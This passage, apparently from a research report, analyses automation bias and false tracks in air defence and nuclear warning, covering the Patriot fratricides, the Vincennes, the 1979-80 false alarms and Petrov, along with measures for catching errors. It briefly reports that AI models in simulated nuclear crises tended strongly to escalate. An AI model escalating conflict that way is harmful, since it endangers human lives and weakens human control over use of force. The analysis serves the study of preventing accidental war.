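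The interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist. This type of interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, and the seeker found a nearby Navy F/A-18. The F/A-18's pilot, Nathan White, died. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

Before the launch, the director could have left the launchers on standby, taken the batteries out of automatic mode or had someone check the track. Afterwards, he could only abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted it, arguing that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He has a good case, because a person who did not mean to fire must first realize that a missile is in the air. The official investigation placed more responsibility on the crews. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*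 (Ricks, 2004) reported that it traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told the newspaper that he did not hold them responsible.

The standby order failed partly because returning a launcher to ready, previously a routine preparation, now also allowed the automatic mode to fire. Once the launchers were ready, the system would fire unless the crew intervened, instead of holding fire by default as it did on standby. The order also didn't help anyone see that a track was false.

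This is the closest of the three cases to spoofing. The interference was accidental, but a false signal reached the system, the software created a track from it, and the weapon fired as designed. The case also shows that firing at a false track can kill someone, because an interceptor that finds no target at the predicted point may home in on a real aircraft.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot launched again during the campaign, but this is weak evidence that the safeguard was a good one, because there were no more ballistic missiles to engage. Hawley points out that such missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval.

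### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Hawley traces both shootdowns to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where the sky was more crowded and tracks were more ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

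In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic because Iraq's Scud missiles left operators too little time to manage each engagement. The Army regarded the results as a great success, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot did not shoot any down, which made the system look safer than it was.

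Over the following years, according to Hawley, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem and that information about it had not reached operator training. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for it, but nobody tested whether they could.

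The Ministry of Defence describes crews trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", with little practice at recognizing false alarms. Soon after the invasion, the Army also identified gaps in training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing which acknowledged that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky had atrophied.

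Michael Vane, the general who commissioned Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crews' difficulty matches the laboratory findings on complacency, but their training also discouraged doubt.

Hawley had a stake in this explanation because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, without success. But the Defense Science Board also concluded that crews had learned to trust the software in a largely automatic system. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

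Crews who had heard only about Patriot's engagements of ballistic missiles would have had good reason to trust it. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine successful and the ninth probably so. Hawley counts the same nine alongside the two friendly aircraft, which means two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18%, were fratricides. Patriot also shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition sorties. Both figures are correct, but the first is closer to what an operator about to fire needs, because it concerns how often the target of a shot is really a missile. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable rate, and they leave out any false tracks that crews recognized and rejected.

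### Automation bias and its rivals

Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot cases as an example of automation bias. They report that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement and did so against a misidentified track. They presumably mean the Tornado, since the batteries that hit the F/A-18 were in automatic mode. Approving that shot was a commission error. It is harder to tell whether over-trust caused it, because the British inquiry found several other contributory factors.

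| Factor in the Tornado's loss | What went wrong | What the British inquiry concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's transponder | It had a fault that its crew did not know about | An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement |
| Battery's identification codes | The crew had no codes for the unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used | This made the accident more likely |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States | A wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft |
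| Software criteria | They covered missiles from around the world | They should have been narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | A delay would probably have led the software to reclassify the aircraft |
| Airspace planning | Return routes did not allow for the position of Patriot batteries | The Tornado might have taken a different route |

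The transponder was arguably the most important single factor, because a working one would have saved the Tornado however much the Patriot crew trusted the software. US Central Command, which ran the war, also emphasized it. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures.

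The missing codes are a weaker explanation because, if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, it would not have answered an unencrypted query either.

Good transponders are only a partial safeguard, because some were bound to fail over the course of 41,000 sorties. The crew was there to prevent such a failure from becoming a shootdown, but poor communications made that harder. The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so it had little outside information to check the symbol on its display against.

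By Jovchevski and colleagues' strict definition, approving the shot was automation bias only if the crew had recognizable evidence against it, and they had very little. The flight path fitted the software's criteria, the crew received no reply, and nobody had trained them to recognize a false alarm. A more experienced officer might still have asked how likely Iraq was to fire an anti-radiation missile, or whether friendly aircraft used that route.

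The evidence is much better that the Army relied on Patriot more than its reliability justified, since tests had already shown the classification errors. The Army had built that reliance into training and doctrine before the crew arrived in Kuwait. Hawley uses the term automation bias but cautions against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had taught them. Central Command found that the crew had followed every procedure, but a crew can do so and still trust the system too much if the procedures require it.

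Automation bias explains less about the F/A-18 shootdown. The director gave what he thought was a preparatory order, not approval to fire on the computer's advice, and the launch followed because he had lost track of the system's mode. Over-trust may have contributed earlier, in treating the false track as real, but a more sceptical director could have given the same order while waiting for better information. Better identification equipment would probably not have helped, because the track was not the aircraft and had no transponder to query.

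### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Kahn and colleagues note that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and that intelligence had suggested an assault that weekend.

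The Vincennes's Aegis system tracked the airliner accurately. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account, the ship's data tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code throughout, and data from a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, agree. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), also supports this. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, which covers the findings, describes an airliner flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

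The crew's belief first stopped matching the data when an operator checked the aircraft's identity. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the operator picked up a military code from a plane still on the ground at Bandar Abbas and attached it to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the match. Aegis had also detected the airliner's civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both kinds, so the civilian code did not rule out a fighter.

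The officer looked for other evidence by having a sailor check the published flight schedule, and the sailor reported that it listed no such flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. The captain, Will Rogers, then heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

Crew members then concluded that the aircraft was descending towards the ship at fighter speed. Rogers ordered two missiles, which destroyed the airliner about nine miles away. He decided to fire a little under four minutes after first treating it as a possible threat. The crew could have read the altitude again in that time, and two readings a few seconds apart would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Rogers could also have held fire for longer, at the risk of letting a real fighter get closer.

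### What Aegis identified

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Aegis detected a civilian code and people decided what the aircraft was. This account is narrower and more convincing than that of Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian. Fighters can send a civilian code too, so detecting one did not amount to identifying the aircraft as an airliner. The evidence better supports the claim that the system's data on height, speed and civilian code were right, and that the crew acted on a belief that contradicted them.

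Once the operator had attached the wrong code to the aircraft, the codes left its identity uncertain, but the altitude data left little doubt that it was not diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed the false report of a descent among the crew's mistakes. Crowe also said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to rule out that the aircraft had come to join the fight. Without that evidence, Rogers fired, although he had no proof that the aircraft was attacking.

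The Vincennes crew expected an attack, misread the Aegis data under severe stress and passed the misreadings to the captain. The case is often used as an example of too little trust in automation, and Kahn and colleagues treat it as a bias against the system. Unlike the Patriot crews, the Vincennes crew would have done better to go by the machine's data. But nothing in these accounts suggests that they considered Aegis unreliable or rejected a recommendation from its software. Telling them to trust the computer more might not have helped, since they thought they were reporting what it showed.

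On the Vincennes, one real signal that an operator attached to the wrong aircraft was enough to start a misidentification that later reports seemed to confirm. A spoofer who knew what a crew expected might need to supply only one such signal. The Vincennes crew had accurate altitude data that could have exposed the mistake, but a capable spoofer would try to falsify that as well.

### Army and Navy practice

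Kahn and colleagues argue that although the Army and Navy used very similar technology, the Army taught its crews to favour the system's output over their own judgement, and the Navy taught the opposite. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

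The contrast in working practice is useful, but it explains the Vincennes shootdown less well than it seems to. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it doesn't show what that crew had learned. The manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty and recommends getting more aircraft to look at the contact. But it also tells sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come. A Navy crew following this rule could also have shot down the silent Tornado.

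The comparison also rests on very few accidents, which happened under different conditions. The Patriot crews were guarding against ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion, while the Vincennes was fighting a sea battle. Neither service has published a rate of wrong engagements that would show which approach is safer.

After 2003 the Army moved towards the Navy's arrangement. Hawley describes a new command post, similar in concept to an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre, that gave more people a view of the wider situation. The Army was implicitly acknowledging that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone. Having more people gives more chances to catch an error, provided they check the evidence separately. On the Vincennes, a large team accepted one operator's mistake, and the main attempt at an independent check, using the flight schedule, produced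 the wrong answer.

In a 2006 test of new Patriot software and the command post, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent, and Hawley found that the crews' training had fallen short. He reported that by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching crews how to question its classifications. But training had not become much longer, personnel rotated out before they became truly proficient, and similar errors still appeared when tests departed from the script. Hawley would keep the automatic mode because he thinks it is necessary against a large missile attack, when crews who trust the system too little could intervene too often and let missiles through.

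The Navy's practice has not prevented fratricide either. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, with a full team in its combat information centre, made the same kind of mistake as a Patriot battery in 2003. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

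### Flight 752 and the F-15Es over Kuwait

In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran was on alert for American retaliation after firing missiles at bases in Iraq. Iran's investigation blamed a crew that had moved its launcher without properly realigning the radar, which made the airliner appear to be approaching from the wrong direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired without permission. Canada and Ukraine criticized the Iranian report as incomplete, so its explanation should be treated with caution. If it is right, the radar detected a real aircraft but displayed it in the wrong place, and a second radar could have revealed the error.

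One confirmed case of friendly fire against aircraft in the 2026 war with Iran may belong with these. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that Congressional Research Service figures list three American F-15Es as lost to friendly fire over Kuwait. It is less certain who fired. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but investigators suspected the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. All the American aircrew survived. If a fighter pilot was responsible, the case reveals little about how crews supervise automated batteries on the ground.

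## From a false picture to accidental escalation

A mistaken shot widens a conflict only if another country responds to it. Suppose the airfield battery fires at a false track, and its interceptor hits a neighbouring country's transport plane. The battery's officers know about the track, but the neighbour's officers know only that someone shot down their plane. They may protest, put their own forces on alert or shoot back.

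The first country then watches real aircraft take off and real radars switch on. If its commanders still think the original track was a missile, this looks like the rest of the attack. Checking the sensors again no longer helps correct the mistake, because they now accurately show a neighbour preparing to fight.

An alert can set off the same sequence even if no one fires a shot. One side may order bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution, and the other side may mistake this for preparation for an attack.

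| Step | Who can still halt it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A false track appears | The operator or a commander | An independent sensor shows nothing |
| The battery fires, or the country raises its alert | Commanders, by standing forces down | The expected attack never arrived |
| The neighbour works out what happened | The neighbour's officers | The shot or alert was a mistake |
| The neighbour responds | Both governments, by talking | The other side will stop too |

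Early in an escalation, correct information about what is in the sky is enough to stop it, but later someone has to believe what another government says. An error can go unnoticed until very late. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that in 2026 American forces already had aircraft in the air to board a Chinese ship when someone discovered that an AI-assisted report about its cargo was false.

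During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow prepared to halt escalation at a late stage. In a declassified 1976 agreement, released by the National Security Archive, they arranged to send "NUCFLASH" messages about nuclear incidents that might start a war.

### Deception by a third country

A third country might create the false track because it wants the other two to fight. The neighbour then knows nothing about the deception and can't call it off. It will deny attacking, but a guilty neighbour would deny it too, so the first country learns very little from the denial.

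The deception doesn't have to last, either. Once the battery has killed the neighbour's aircrew, the two countries have a real quarrel, and exposing the false track a week later may not end it.

The falsified tracks of June 2021, in which two NATO warships appeared to approach a Russian base, show how escalation could begin. If Russian commanders had responded by firing on real NATO ships, Russia and NATO would have been fighting each other, regardless of who created the tracks. But Russia had its own ways of looking for ships near its base, and a third country trying to provoke a fight would have to fool those too, at least until someone fired. The deception also depends on the victim already believing that its neighbour might attack, so it is more likely to work on countries that are already close to fighting.

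Public evidence for this danger consists mostly of warnings. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes a Senate report in which Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart worried that an adversary could insert stray data into the American warning system and confuse everyone who used it. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a group convened by RAND had a similar worry, that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone had fed wrong information. Neither describes a case in which this happened.

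### How certain a commander should be

The earlier rule for choosing between firing defaults also gives a threshold for acting on a warning. Let *p* now stand for the probability that an attack is real, not that the target is wrong. *C*₁ is the cost of acting when there is no attack, and *C*₂ is the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting does less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

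If acting wrongly is four times as bad as failing to act, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%.

Each possible action has its own threshold for how likely an attack must be to justify it. Starting bomber engines for no reason wastes fuel and may worry the other side, but commanders can reverse it in minutes. If a needless start is only 1/99 as bad as losing the bombers on the ground, the threshold for starting the engines is 1%. An alarm that justifies starting the engines can therefore be far too weak to justify firing.

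Now take an illustrative warning system that detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no attack. Before the alarm, the commander thinks the chance of an attack is one in 10,000. This starting estimate is called the prior. After the alarm, the probability is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 9\%$$

The result is low because attacks are rare. In ten million such occasions, 1,000 would involve an attack and 990 of those would set off the alarm, but there would also be 9,999 false alarms. A low prior is realistic in peacetime. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, American command centres held more than 3,000 conference calls about possible missile launches in 1979 and 1980. None of those launches was an attack on the United States.

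The alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also sounds an alarm, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990, and the probability reaches about 99%. If the second display copies the first, the probability stays at 9%. A commander who mistakes the copy for independent confirmation will pass the 80% threshold without learning anything new. This is the most dangerous form of the sensor-fusion problem because a spoofer would need to corrupt only one source.

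Biased reporting can have the same effect. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes VRYAN, a Cold War Soviet computer program that compared American and Soviet strength. Leaders were supposed to use it to judge when they would have to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' existing fears, and the program's assessments then strengthened those fears. Many reports that seemed separate reflected the same belief, even though nobody had spoofed the data.

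### When distrust is a mistake

Too little trust leads to the opposite error. Suppose the two countries are in a crisis and the prior is one in ten. The same alarm now means that an attack is about 99% likely. But the operator remembers several false alarms and treats this one as only ten times likelier during an attack, instead of 990 times. The operator's estimate is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.1}{10 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} \approx 53\%$$

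This is below 80%, so the operator holds back from an attack that is almost certainly real.

The possibility of spoofing makes this harder to judge. If there is a 5% chance that a third country is feeding in a false attack, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and an attack is only about 68% likely after an alarm. If the chance is about 10%, the sceptical operator's figure of 53% is correct. A commander in a real crisis would have little basis for choosing between 1% and 10%, and the choice could determine whether the commander fires.

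Holding back prevents escalation whenever the alarm is false. When the alarm is real, *C*₂ is the extra harm that prompt action would have prevented, not all the harm of the attack. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait until it is certain and still retaliate, which keeps *C*₂ fairly low. A country that could lose all its missiles on the ground may consider waiting during a real attack far worse than acting on a false alarm. If *C*₂ is four times *C*₁, the threshold falls to 20%.

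Horowitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, roughly, American officials worried more about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a disarming attack. The same warning could therefore lead two careful governments to different decisions.

Holding back may also invite an attack if an opponent expects hesitation to last long enough for a first strike to succeed. Leaders who fear this may turn to pre-delegation, in which they decide before a crisis to give junior commanders or a machine the authority to respond. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the usual example. Horowitz and colleagues describe it as a network of sensors that looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the system detected one and received no communication from the military's General Staff, it waited, perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, and then gave launch authority to duty officers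 in a bunker.

Accounts of Perimeter differ, and some former Soviet officials said such a system was never put into service. Its reported purpose complicates the argument against pre-delegation. With retaliation guaranteed, Soviet leaders would have felt less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, which could have made a false alarm easier to ignore. But the system would also have left the final decision to a few officers cut off from everyone else.

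### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike because a simulated attack had reached the live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in a memorandum for President Carter that officers noticed anomalies within a minute (forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, 1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but working radars detected none and satellites didn't confirm the launches. A conference of senior officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

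This was an ordinary system error whose exact cause is still unclear. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

The independent sensors provided a check on the first source. In the illustrative system, if a separate sensor that would detect 99% of attacks shows nothing, the odds of an attack fall about a hundredfold. In peacetime, the probability of an attack after one alarm would fall from 9% to about 0.1%. In the crisis example, it would fall from 99% to about 52%, which is still frightening but below the threshold for firing.

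Accounts disagree about how far the 1979 alarm spread. Brown wrote that nobody had ordered American nuclear forces to a higher alert, although fighters and an airborne command post had taken off. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. According to a headline in a National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, two minutes after officials had ruled one out by Brown's account. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had the Pentagon's information, but he also wanted to reassure the president. The discrepancy matters because the Soviet Union would have found missile and bomber alerts most threatening.

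Five days later, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Carter in a message that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). He was especially concerned by press reports that nobody had told top American leaders about the warning at the time. The US government replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, and the Soviets complained about that too. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert as it happened. When journalists later asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

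The record of 3 June 1980 shows how people can go on responding to a display that they have good reason to doubt. A faulty chip at NORAD was putting the digit 2 into messages that normally reported zero missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reconstructs what followed:

- At 2.25 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.
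- At 2.27 the command ordered bomber crews to start their engines.
- At 2.28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the bomber crews soon shut their engines down.
- At 2.39, with more false missiles on the displays, a Pentagon duty officer called a conference. Ten minutes later he raised it to a higher level, although everyone reportedly believed the data was false.
- At 2.51 an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.
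- At 2.58 Strategic Air Command ended its alert.

Starting the engines was defensible under the cost rule because commanders could reverse it quickly. The higher-level conference is harder to explain. The Senate report said that officers called it to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that this account is far too generous and that the officers were following checklists that had no option for a display they did not trust. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command again had its crews start their engines. Its alert lasted 13 minutes longer than the conference that had found no attack.

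One of these false warnings nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by phone at three in the morning that hundreds of Soviet missiles were on their way, and then in a second call that there were 2,200. He had decided that the United States must hit back and was about a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. He changed his mind only because of these independent sensors. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

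### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported one American missile launch and then four more. The warning system gave the attack its highest confidence rating, although the satellite had detected only bright light. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the system misread a natural signal, sunlight reflected into the satellite's sensor by high clouds over a missile base in Montana.

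Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction to his superiors. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, suggests that worldwide nuclear war could have followed if an officer who simply trusted the system had been on duty instead.

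There are good reasons to doubt this. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and at least three levels of command stood between him and a decision. Forden and colleagues think the alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically, so his superiors might have known about it whatever he did. Soviet forces were also organized to absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, its next step would probably have been a preliminary command that prepared forces to retaliate, with no launch until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.

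These doubts make a war much less likely but do not rule one out. Plans can change under pressure, and Forden and colleagues say it is unclear what launch arrangements applied that night. Petrov could not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed warning. His judgement was valuable because it gave them a reason to stop early, even if they would probably have stopped later without it.

Petrov's reasoning would be a poor defence against a deceiver, who could show hundreds of missiles. The simulated attack of 1979 showed a huge strike, but officers rejected it because the radar and satellite data did not match the display. Faking a believable number of missiles is easy compared with deceiving several separate sensors at once.

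### What wargames add

The false alarms show how people behaved inside one warning system, but not how two countries with automated weapons might respond to each other. Researchers have explored this with wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which human players represented countries in a future Asian crisis. In the scenario, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China dominates the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance its power, and every side has autonomous weapons.

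The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve. This is risky because an opponent may not notice a change in a software setting, in which case the player has given up some control for nothing. Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at recognizing attempts to de-escalate.

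This game was exploratory, so it shows that such escalation is possible but does not measure how likely it is. Its result also concerns deliberate acts with unforeseen effects, not mistakes caused by false images. It is relevant to spoofing mainly because fast responses would leave less time to discover a mistake.

Another game design comes closer to simulating an accident. A Taiwan scenario from the Hoover Institution (2023) begins with a Chinese exercise that resembles an invasion and an American carrier group moving towards the strait. An experiment set in the same kind of crisis gave American players a new weapon that could fire automatically. Before their second move, they learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they had to recommend a response. A game like this can test how people handle an accident by their own side, but the organizers scripted China's reaction,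 so it can't test how the other side would interpret the accident, which is the least predictable step in the sequence.

Some researchers replace the human players with AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite work in which such models tended strongly to escalate simulated nuclear crises under time pressure. This is a reason to be wary of software that recommends military responses, but it is not evidence of how human leaders would behave.

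### Why one error rarely starts a war

Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war. They write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. They also cite a 1995 article in which Dan Reiter argues that countries almost never start wars to pre-empt an expected attack. Even the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 did not lead to a full-scale war between Iran and the United States.

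Political control helps explain this record. A false warning has to persuade several levels of command, and the leaders at the top usually have strong reasons to avoid a war. Time also helps, as in 1979, when Brezhnev responded to the alarm with a letter five days after everyone knew that no missiles were coming.

A simple calculation shows how much these obstacles can reduce the risk. Suppose that 20% of false identifications lead to a shot or a visible alert, the other side considers 30% of those deliberate, it uses force in 30% of those cases, and nobody halts the exchange in 20% of the cases that remain. The chance that one false identification starts a wider conflict is then

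$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.0036$$

or about one in 280. But a crisis can affect every step at once, because commanders are readier to fire and governments are readier to assume the worst. If all four figures double, the chance rises sixteenfold, to about one in 17.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear stability will still depend mainly on whether countries can retaliate after a first strike. This fits the cost rule well, since a country whose forces would survive a first strike risks less by waiting. The paper also argues that automation bias may decrease as people gain experience with AI. This is less certain, because experienced pilots made more omission errors than novices in one of the earlier experiments.

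The historical record is reassuring but covers few cases. If each of the four main alarms between 1979 and 1983 had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of getting through all four safely would still have been about 66%. GAO, Congress's audit office, later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* cites political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a serious political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time.

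Faster weapons could also remove the pause between one incident and the next. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarizes the fear of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another before people can intervene. The name recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes. No authority above two countries can suspend a battle the way an exchange can suspend trading. No flash war has happened, so this is still a concern about future weapons.

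Deliberate deception weakens the sceptical case more directly. The Cold War alarms mostly came one at a time and in peacetime, but a third country could wait for a crisis and then send a second false signal just as officials began to doubt the first.

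## Measures to help people catch and stop errors

To correct an error, an operator needs a visible sign of it, a reason to doubt the system, time to act and a way to stop the system. No single measure supplies all four. A second sensor can provide the sign, but waiting for its data takes time, and an abort button is useless to someone who sees nothing wrong. There are few public tests of these measures against deliberate deception, so the case for most of them rests on past accidents, experiments with ordinary errors and an understanding of how each measure works.

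### Checking the inputs

Independent sensors have the best record of catching false data. In 1979 and 1980, ordinary system errors made missile attacks appear on American screens, and independent sensors showed that the attacks were not real. Webcams also exposed ship tracks near Sevastopol that had been deliberately falsified.

When a second sensor shows nothing, the operator has to know what it could have seen. Suppose it never shows an object that isn't there, and detects a real one with probability *s*. Its silence then changes the odds that the object is real as follows:

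$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (1 - s)$$

If a battery operator is 90% sure that a track is a missile, and a neighbouring radar that detects 99% of such missiles shows nothing, the probability falls to about 8%. If hills hide low-flying missiles from that radar and it detects only 60% of them, the probability falls only to 78%. The operator therefore needs to know the other radar's coverage before an emergency. Even a good second radar doesn't help if it receives the same false signal or its data arrives too late.

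A digital signature helps people detect faked image files. The camera or ground station uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the file has changed since. Without the secret key, a forger can't sign a fake, however convincing it looks. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. A camera that films a wooden decoy of a rocket launcher still produces a correctly signed image, and a drone with a false satellite position signs the wrong coordinates. Older images and pictures from civilians often have no signature, so analysts may get used to ignoring a missing one. A stolen key is worse, because fakes signed with it pass the same check as genuine images.

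Forgery detectors can screen unsigned images, but they work better for prompting a slower check than for deciding whether an image is real. The most accurate detector in the hardest Oak Ridge test missed 28% of fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of real images. If one image in 100 is fake, a clean result from that detector lowers the chance of a fake from 1% to about 0.3%, but an analyst may well treat the result as proof that the image is real.

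Showing the age and source of data mainly helps people catch stale data. The useful date is when someone last observed the place, because copying or editing a database entry can make an old observation look new. Listing the source can also reveal that three apparent confirmations come from one broadcast. However, spoofed data is usually recent, so showing its date could make it more persuasive.

The table shows which kinds of falsehood each measure can expose.

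| Measure | Decoy | False sensor signal | Faked image file | Software misreading a true image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | If the decoy looks wrong to it | If the signal does not reach it | Usually | Often |
| Digital signature | No | No | Yes, unless the forger has the key | No |
| Forgery detector | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Age and source of data | No | If it reveals a shared source | If the file has no known source | No |
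| Original image on screen | Rarely | No | Rarely | Often |

### What the screen shows

Showing the original image gives the operator a chance to overrule software that has misread it. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) is one of the few studies that show how this can go wrong with people supervising drones. In it, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested an interface for search-and-rescue drones that displayed a map, live video and short explanations of what each drone was doing. They analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each watched one of five recordings of about 90 seconds, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

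Video may do little to help people catch errors if the picture is small or unclear. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experts accepted that a person was there. The online workers correctly answered 23% of the questions about what was happening, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which a drone correctly reported mist. Yet 81% of them had looked at the video of the supposed person or said they wanted to. The most common complaint about this recording was that objects in the video were hard to recognize.

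Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, and they cite earlier research in which explanations raised trust in a system whether or not it was right. Their own experiment cannot establish that conclusion because every recording included an explanation, so there was no comparison group without one. The researchers also staged an ordinary mistake by the drone, not an attempt to deceive it.

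The study does offer some evidence about the length of explanations. When two drones reported events at once and one was wrong, 64% of online viewers with brief explanations understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those with detailed ones. The study spread 78 people over five recordings, so this difference could easily be due to chance. But viewers of both versions complained that things happened too fast, and only about 20% reported watching both drones' video.

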